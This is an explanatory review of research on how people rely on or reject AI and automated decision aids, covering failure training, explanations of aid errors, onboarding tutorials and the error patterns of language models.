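*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-sided measurement with skilled people in a quiz tournament. It covers 24 matches between teams drawn from 23 experienced quiz players and 16 AI agents. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. On one type of question, the human players first agreed on an answer, then saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

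The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. When their first answer was wrong and an agent had the right one, they failed to adopt it in 3.9% of cases. When their first answer was right, they switched to an agent's wrong one in 1.7% of cases. Under-reliance was more common than over-reliance, but both were rare. In 1,440 decisions, there were roughly 22 missed opportunities and 10 bad switches, all from nine teams.

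The rates are low partly because the players had no answer, or weren't confident in the one they had, in about half of cases. They then adopted an agent's answer 96.3% of the time. Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one of the two agents supported the team's wrong answer. In those cases, disuse of the correct agent resulted from misplaced trust in the other one, and a general warning about AI errors might not have helped.

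On the other type of question, players raced to answer, and an agent could answer for the team before anyone had checked its answer. Teams could mute an agent they didn't trust. In one match, an agent that was 90% confident answered "Willy Wonka" when the correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute it. Muting was often a good decision. The agents answered wrongly in the race 29.4% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the humans, and eight of the nine teams scored more by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on. Rejecting an aid is disuse only if relying on it would have given better results, so for those eight teams muting was not disuse overall.

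The exception was a strong team that muted its agents too readily. Across all teams, 73% of mutings came later than ideal and 18% came too early, but the early ones came an average of 9.8 questions too soon in a 20-question game. Gor and colleagues also state that the average muting came 3.4 questions too early. That doesn't fit their other figures, because the early mutings could shift the average by only about 1.8 questions. It is safer to conclude that teams usually kept a bad agent slightly too long and occasionally muted an agent far too soon.

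Strong teams tended to under-rely on the agents' suggestions and weak teams to over-rely, so the same lesson about AI errors could help a weak team and hurt a strong one. Teams also improved with practice. When the two agents disagreed and one was right, teams that had no right answer of their own chose correctly 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% later. These players had seen the agents fail repeatedly and had become better at using them, and failure training should aim for the same result.

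### The cost of rejecting a much better aid

In the example with the 90% aid, disuse meant 15 fewer correct decisions in 100. The gap can now be much larger. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. The company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. A physician of average ability who ignored such a system would make 47 fewer correct diagnoses in 100 hard cases than one who followed it, and 33 fewer in 100 emergency cases.

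Few physicians would ignore the system completely, but even selective distrust would lead to many errors. If the system's errors are unrelated to the physician's, only the system would be right in about 53 of 100 hard cases, and only the physician in about six. A physician who overruled the system in all six of those cases but also rejected one in nine of its useful corrections would do no better than one who always accepted its advice. If physicians tend to err on the same cases as the system, there is even more reason to accept its advice.

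Microsoft's figures don't measure how well physicians would do with the system's advice. A physician may recognise a correct diagnosis on reading it, and may also notice an absurd one. The physicians in Pakistan who worked with a language model gained a great deal from it, but still did worse than the model alone.

Improving an aid also doesn't guarantee that people will use it more. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) describes an experiment in which 127 people tried to distinguish signals from noise, with and without a diagnostic aid. People generally get less out of such aids than they could, and the paper concludes that they use them less efficiently as the aids become more useful. If this holds for AI advice, the loss from disuse will grow as systems improve, and a training course designed around the errors of older systems could make it worse.

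### Whether failure training causes disuse

Extra checking is not disuse if people still accept correct advice. Few researchers who tested training measured this. Skitka didn't report how many correct recommendations her briefed students rejected. In the Berlin experiments on failure exposure, researchers compared the readings students opened and the errors they made when the aid failed, but don't appear to have compared how often trained and untrained students rejected a correct diagnosis.

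Indirect evidence suggests that they seldom did. The students in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues in 2012 showed that people can check an aid thoroughly and keep using it, although these students had not seen the aid fail. In the second experiment, students who had seen an early failure took no longer than the others to accept or reject the aid's diagnoses.

Two driving studies come closer to measuring disuse. In the road test by Zhang, Guo and colleagues, drivers who had faced the limits of driving automation in a simulator used it about as much as drivers who had read manuals. This gives no sign that the training discouraged use, but with 12 drivers in each group, the study could have missed a moderate decline. Ebadi and Roberts included harmless situations to see whether their trained drivers took over unnecessarily, but the wording of their result leaves this unclear.

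Jones and colleagues' experiments with language models also suggest that experience can increase use, since feedback taught people to use a good adviser as well as to avoid a bad one. But the good adviser was always right, so the experiments don't show whether a few errors would have discouraged people from using it.

Warnings can also lead people to underestimate a machine. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Barg-Walkow and Rogers told people that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, when it was 75% reliable for everyone. After using it, people who had been told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those who had been told 90% came closer to the truth. Telling people accurately that an aid errs a quarter of the time may therefore leave them thinking that it errs more often. Exaggerating its reliability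 would be a poor remedy, since people would have less reason to check it and would be right to feel deceived.

The Berlin students mostly kept using the aid, while people in the forecasting and soldier-detection studies rejected better aids, probably in large part because only the students could check the advice. A student who doubted a diagnosis could open the readings. Someone who had seen a slide for less than a second, or who had to forecast a stranger's career, could not check the aid, so the main choice left was whether to follow it. If this explanation is right, failure training is fairly safe when people can verify an aid's advice and riskier when they can't. The studies also differ in how often the aid erred and whether people were free to abandon it, so the explanation still needs a direct test.

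The necessary data should be easy to collect. In the second Berlin experiment, each of the 88 students received one wrong diagnosis at the end, but together they received about 1,100 correct ones. Researchers using this design could compare how often students with and without an early failure rejected a correct diagnosis, and would have far more cases than they have for commission errors.

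## Explaining why the aid errs

Students looking for camouflaged soldiers came to distrust even a reliable aid after seeing it make mistakes. In the third study of their 2003 paper, Dzindolet and colleagues prevented this by telling students why the aid might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

The explanation therefore reduced disuse but could also cause misuse. Suppose users are right 75% of the time on their own, and an explanation leads them to follow their aid in 20 more cases out of 100. If the aid is right 90% of the time, they gain about three correct decisions. If it is right only 60% of the time, they lose about three. An explanation that makes people rely equally on good and bad aids helps them only if most of the aids are good.

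A correct explanation of why an aid errs may not help people spot its errors. Suppose an aid sometimes mistakes a soldier-shaped shadow for a soldier. Someone who knows this can understand the mistake and has less reason to think the aid is broken. In principle, they also know which images to doubt. But in the 2001 version of the task, each slide appeared too briefly for anyone to examine a shadow.

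### Excuses, predictions and instructions for checking

An explanation of why the aid errs can excuse an error by attributing it to a cause that is unlikely to recur. It can predict errors by naming the conditions in which they are common. It can also show people how to check the aid's advice, for example by identifying which reading would look different if a diagnosis were wrong. Predictions and instructions for checking help people tell the aid's good advice from its bad advice, while an excuse only changes how much they trust the aid overall.

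In the earlier Bayesian illustration, a user who had believed the machine was perfect expected an error rate of 0.2% after 20 correct outputs, and 8.7% after one failure. If the user accepts an excuse and disregards the failure, the expected rate returns to 0.2% and the user goes back to not checking. This is sensible if, say, a technician has found and replaced a broken sensor, but otherwise the user is ignoring evidence that the machine errs.

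Suppose the user learns instead that the aid has trouble in dim light, and that four of the 21 outputs, including the wrong one, came in dim light. Applying the illustration's rule to each condition separately gives an expected error rate of 2/6, or 33%, in dim light and 1/19, or about 5%, in good light. Compared with having no explanation, the user now trusts the aid more in good light and much less in dim light.

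Both the excuse and the prediction can raise a user's overall trust, so researchers can't tell from trust ratings which of them an explanation provided. They have to look separately at what people do when the aid is likely to fail. Beggiato and Krems did something like this, and so could tell that drivers who had read a correct description came to trust the cruise control more but stayed alert where it might fail.

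### What a good prediction is worth

Suppose an aid makes 10 errors in 100 cases, and 8 of them fall in 20 cases that a user can recognise. The table assumes that a check always exposes an error if there is one. It counts both the effort of checking and the harm from errors the user misses, in units of one check.

| Cases checked | Errors caught | Total cost if an error is as bad as 20 checks | Total cost if an error is as bad as 100 checks |
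|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 20 at random | 2 on average | 180 | 820 |
| The 20 recognisable cases | 8 | 60 | 220 |
| All 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

The user who knows where the errors tend to be catches four times as many with the same amount of work. But the other 80 cases still contain two errors, a rate of 2.5%, so they are worth checking too if missing an error is more than 40 times as bad as doing a check. That may well be true for a pilot or a doctor, so an explanation that persuades them to check only the suspicious cases could do harm.

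Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, define two measures of whether a group of cases is worth teaching. *Coverage* is the share of all the aid's errors that fall in the group, here 8/10. The *error ratio* is the number of wrong outputs in the group divided by the number of right ones, here 8/12, or about 0.67. A description such as "complex problem solving" may cover most of the errors, but it also includes too many correct answers to be much use. Users will seldom meet a case that fits a very narrow description.

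People also have to recognise the risky cases. Suppose a user spots only half of the 20 risky cases and checks 10 ordinary ones by mistake. Those 10 risky cases would yield four errors on average and the ordinary ones a quarter of an error, so the user would still catch about twice as many errors as by checking at random. A prediction can be useful even when people apply it poorly, as long as they don't completely confuse the risky cases with the safe ones.

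### Telling operators about response bias

Many aids trade off false alarms against misses, and their designers can shift the balance in either direction. An aid's tendency to report too much or too little is its response bias. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested whether knowing about this bias helps operators.

Seventy people at a Canadian university searched sonar images of the seafloor for naval mines. In some blocks of trials, an automatic system drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. The system was right on 83 of 100 images in both of its settings, but one setting produced six false alarms and 11 misses, and the other produced 12 false alarms and five misses. All participants learned that the system was imperfect and saw examples of its false alarms and misses. Before each block, half of them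 also learned how often to expect false alarms and whether the system would tend to find more mines or fewer.

The informed participants trusted the system more (p = 0.04). They were about equally ready to report a mine in both settings, whereas uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the system gave more false alarms. But the informed participants were no better at telling mines from other objects.

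The information could not have helped them very much. In the setting with more misses, 11 of the system's 17 errors were among the 55 images it left unmarked, so an operator who took extra care with those 55% of the images would cover 65% of the errors. In the other setting, 12 of the 17 errors were among the 57 marked images, so extra care with 57% of the images would cover 71% of the errors. In the invented example above, extra care with only 20% of the cases covered 80% of the errors.

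It's also doubtful that the participants should have trusted the system more. Across both groups, they were right on 81% and 82% of images when they used it, and on 84% in a later block without it. Practice makes this comparison imprecise, since they were right on only 70% in their first unaided block. Still, the system was about as accurate as they were, and the disclosure raised trust in it without improving detection. As in the third study by Dzindolet and colleagues, knowing more about the aid's errors made people think better of it.

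### Reliability that depends on the situation

An aid may err rarely in some situations and often in others. Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson called this context-related reliability in a 2004 study of how people detect automation failures, and Lee and See recommended that training cover it.

Masalonis tested training of this kind in 2003, using an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. According to Oduor (2006), in *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, people who learned which factors affected the aid's reliability did not perform better overall. They reported more conflicts, both real and imagined, perhaps because knowing that the aid's reliability varied made them more cautious. But they were also more likely to accept the aid's judgments without question, which was usually right. Oduor takes this to mean that the training let people save effort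 when the aid was reliable without doing worse at the task.

A prediction can therefore be useful even if it doesn't help users catch more errors, because a user who has been checking everything can stop checking where the aid is dependable. A researcher who counted only checks would see a decline and might call it complacency. Comparing how often people check in risky situations with how often they check in safe ones would show whether they have become complacent or more selective.

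In Oduor's own experiment, participants managed a simulated city, adding hospitals, housing and businesses to keep the population healthy, while an aid made suggestions. The aid was reliable for some participants and unreliable for others. Some also saw the aid's procedure for choosing its suggestions, as text or as a diagram. Seeing the procedure affected how much people said they trusted the aid, but the format made no difference. However, a person can follow every step of a procedure without knowing in which cities it gives bad advice. Oduor also notes that the explanation may help little if the procedure is too complex to follow or has little bearing on the task.

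### Tutorials on where a model errs

Engineers can often predict what will make a sensor fail. A machine-learning model's errors are less obvious, and someone has to find them before users can be taught about them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the search. Their program, IntegrAI, looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group, and the program refines the description by looking for counterexamples. In one example, the first description was of a highway at night in various kinds of weather. After two rounds, it also specified light traffic, which was the feature that set the group apart.

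The researchers then taught these descriptions to users in a tutorial, which they call onboarding. For each group of cases, the user

1. tries one example, with the AI's output on the screen,
2. finds out whether their own answer and the AI's were right, and
3. reads the description of the whole group, with advice on whether to rely on the AI there, the accuracy of people and of the AI, and more examples to look through.

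At the end, users repeat the lessons they got wrong.

In the main test, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from a car. The AI was right 78% of the time and people 72%. People working with the AI were 5.2% more accurate with the tutorial than without it.

Before the lessons, users also saw a card listing the AI's accuracy for different kinds of image. The AI was right on 90% of images with more than five traffic lights, 62% of those with one to four, and 86% of those with none. Users can't directly use these large differences to predict errors, because they don't yet know whether the image contains a traffic light. Accuracy differed much less from the average in categories that were easier to recognise, such as images without cars (83%) and images taken in daytime or overcast weather (75%).

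The second test used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions on 57 subjects. GPT-3.5-turbo, the AI in this test, answered 69% of the questions correctly and added a one-sentence explanation to each answer. Here the tutorial had no effect. Showing people a recommendation to use or ignore the AI, without the tutorial, made them less accurate.

Some of the same researchers had earlier let users work out the groups from examples. Only half of the users described the groups correctly, and that half performed significantly better than the rest. This suggests that people often don't find the pattern just from seeing examples of errors, and that finding it helps. But the users who found it may have been better at the task anyway.

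Descriptions have also helped without lessons. In 2023 Ángel Alexander Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong showed people descriptions of how an AI performed on particular kinds of case in three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. The descriptions could make people more accurate, both by helping them notice the AI's failures and by encouraging them to rely on it where it was more accurate than they were. A general warning doesn't provide both benefits. However, as Mozannar and colleagues point out, the AI was simulated and the researchers had made up the descriptions to match. In practice, somebody would have to discover the AI's weaknesses first, and might describe them badly.

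### Why language models are harder to teach

Stringham and colleagues investigated why the tutorial had failed for the language model. One possibility was that the model's errors had no pattern worth teaching. To test this, they grouped exam questions by subject and school mathematics problems by the skill required, and looked for groups in which a model was wrong at least a third of the time (an error ratio of at least 0.5).

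Such groups existed, but the share of errors they covered varied widely. On the mathematics exam questions, every subject met this standard for GPT-3.5-turbo, so the groups covered all of its errors. On the health exam questions, two subjects met it and accounted for 36.7% of the errors. On the school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such groups, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had only one, with 11.2% of its errors, so a user who learned that weak topic would still be unprepared for most of its mistakes.

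This is probably a general difficulty with good models. When developers find a topic on which a model fails a third of the time, they have good reason to fix it, and the errors that remain are likely to be rarer and more scattered. Two models are too few to establish a trend, though, and the errors might form groups that the skill labels don't capture. Both models are also old now, so a tutorial about either would be out of date.

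The program might also have described the patterns badly. Stringham and colleagues tested whether automated methods could rediscover the weak groups, and had a language model score the descriptions from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). IntegrAI's descriptions scored 3.25 at best. The researchers checked examples by hand and found that descriptions scoring 3 often left out something important, so users of the original tutorial may have learned inaccurate lessons. A simpler method, in which a language model read all the wrong answers and described what they had in common, often scored close to 4 or above it.

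Finally, the tutorial may have taught people something that the original test didn't measure. Someone may learn from it that the model is likely to be wrong about an anatomy question but not know the answer either, so their accuracy stays the same. Stringham and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 20 people, using the same exam questions and descriptions, and asked them only whether they would use the AI for each question.

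After the tutorial, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting when the model would fail (p = 0.0009). Those without graduate training in computer science improved by 20 percentage points and the others by 11. The results varied widely by subject:

| Type of question | Correct predictions before the tutorial | Correct predictions after it |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
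| Matching none of the taught patterns | 0% | 63% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

People seem to have done worse on some subjects because they applied a description to questions it didn't fit. In the worked example, a user who confused half the risky cases with ordinary ones still gained from the explanation. Those who went from 64% to 12% would have done better without it.

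The overall improvement is also less certain than the small p-value suggests. Participants answered the same 20 questions before and after the tutorial, and no control group answered them twice without it, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the questions again. The large improvement on questions that matched none of the taught patterns supports this explanation. With 20 questions per person spread over 15 categories, the figures for individual categories are rough.

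The participants were mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends. The researchers had first tried paid online workers but trusted only two of six to have understood the task. A tutorial for the general public would have to be much simpler.

### Explanations of single answers

AI systems often explain individual answers. For example, a chatbot may give reasons for recommending a treatment, or a program may highlight the words that led it to classify a message as fraud. Each of these explanations supports one output, whereas a fallibility explanation is about the aid's errors in general and should make people doubt some outputs more than others.

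Explanations of single answers can make people accept wrong advice. Mozannar and colleagues report that studies have often found no benefit from such explanations, and sometimes harm. They suggest that using an explanation to check an answer may take too much effort, or that the explanation may not allow the user to check it. If a chatbot says a drug is safe "because trials found no serious side effects", the user still has to find the trials to check the answer.

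The explanation can also be wrong about the model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes explanations that are plausible to a reader from those that are faithful to how the model reached its answer. An unfaithful explanation may give users unjustified confidence and hide how the model fails. Its wording can add to the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people take statements without hedging as confident, and language models often write this way.

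Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) compared explanations with direct access to evidence in *Show me the evidence*. They asked 208 online workers to judge eight factual claims each. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict of true or false and a percentage for its certainty. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, such as a conflict between two sources. All participants could open the two documents on which the model had based its verdict. They then chose to use the verdict or do more research.

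Participants most often named the documents as their most useful source of information, whether the model was right or wrong and whether or not they had seen an explanation. But those who had an explanation used the documents less. They turned to the documents when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed, which protects people only from bad explanations they can recognize. Participants who trusted the system more tended to use the explanations more and rely less on the documents. The people who most needed to check the system's answers may therefore have been the least likely to do so, although this is only a correlation.

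The documents were one click away, in the same window. In earlier research that Warren and colleagues describe, a language model listed its sources as links to other websites, and people opened at least one only 22% to 28% of the time. The tasks were different, so we can't attribute the contrast to convenience alone. But it fits the rule that a check is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is larger than *c*. A prediction raises *p* for the risky answers, and evidence that is easy to reach lowers *c* for every answer.

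An explanation of uncertainty can partly serve as a fallibility explanation. If it shows that two sources disagree about a date, the reader knows which answer to doubt and what to look up. For that reason, Warren and colleagues expected explanations of uncertainty to be more useful than explanations of the verdict. However, they depend on the model detecting its own problem, so they can't help with errors it makes confidently.

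### Explanation together with failure exposure

Failure exposure and explanation have different weaknesses, so it's natural to combine them. Trainees who only experience failures may miss the pattern behind them, as half of the users did in the earlier study by Mozannar and his colleagues. People who only read about failures may not act on what they know, like the drivers who had studied the owner's manual but still seldom took control in time.

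The more successful kinds of training already combine experience of mistakes with explanations. The 3M exercise for drivers and the tutorial by Mozannar and colleagues both let people experience mistakes, their own or the AI's, and then explained them. But neither experiment included a group that experienced the mistakes without the explanations, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

Two other experiments come closer. All of Beggiato and Krems's drivers experienced the same cruise control failures. Reading about the failures beforehand helped mainly by making drivers careful before the first one. In the third study by Dzindolet and colleagues, the explanation increased reliance among students who also saw the aid err, whether or not that reliance was warranted. The drivers could tell which situations to worry about, which may be why the explanation made them careful instead of just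 more trusting.

No experiment appears to have compared explanation, exposure, both and neither, and counted how often people accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice. Such an experiment would have to be large. In the second Berlin experiment, about 5% of students who had experienced an early failure followed the later wrong diagnosis. If an explanation reduced this to 1%, researchers would need about 280 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. They could use fewer people if the cases were harder, because exposure alone would then leave more errors to prevent.

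Such an experiment could also test whether explaining a failure makes trainees more careful with the aid's other functions. The Berlin students who had trained with missed alarms took no extra care with diagnoses, and had little reason to think the two were connected. A trainer could tell them that a single faulty sensor can cause both missed alarms and wrong diagnoses. In the earlier example of an aid that might be badly built, one missed alarm was a good reason to doubt the diagnoses too, because both errors could have the same cause. If trainees reason similarly, those who hear about the sensor should check the next diagnosis more carefully than those who have only seen the alarm fail.
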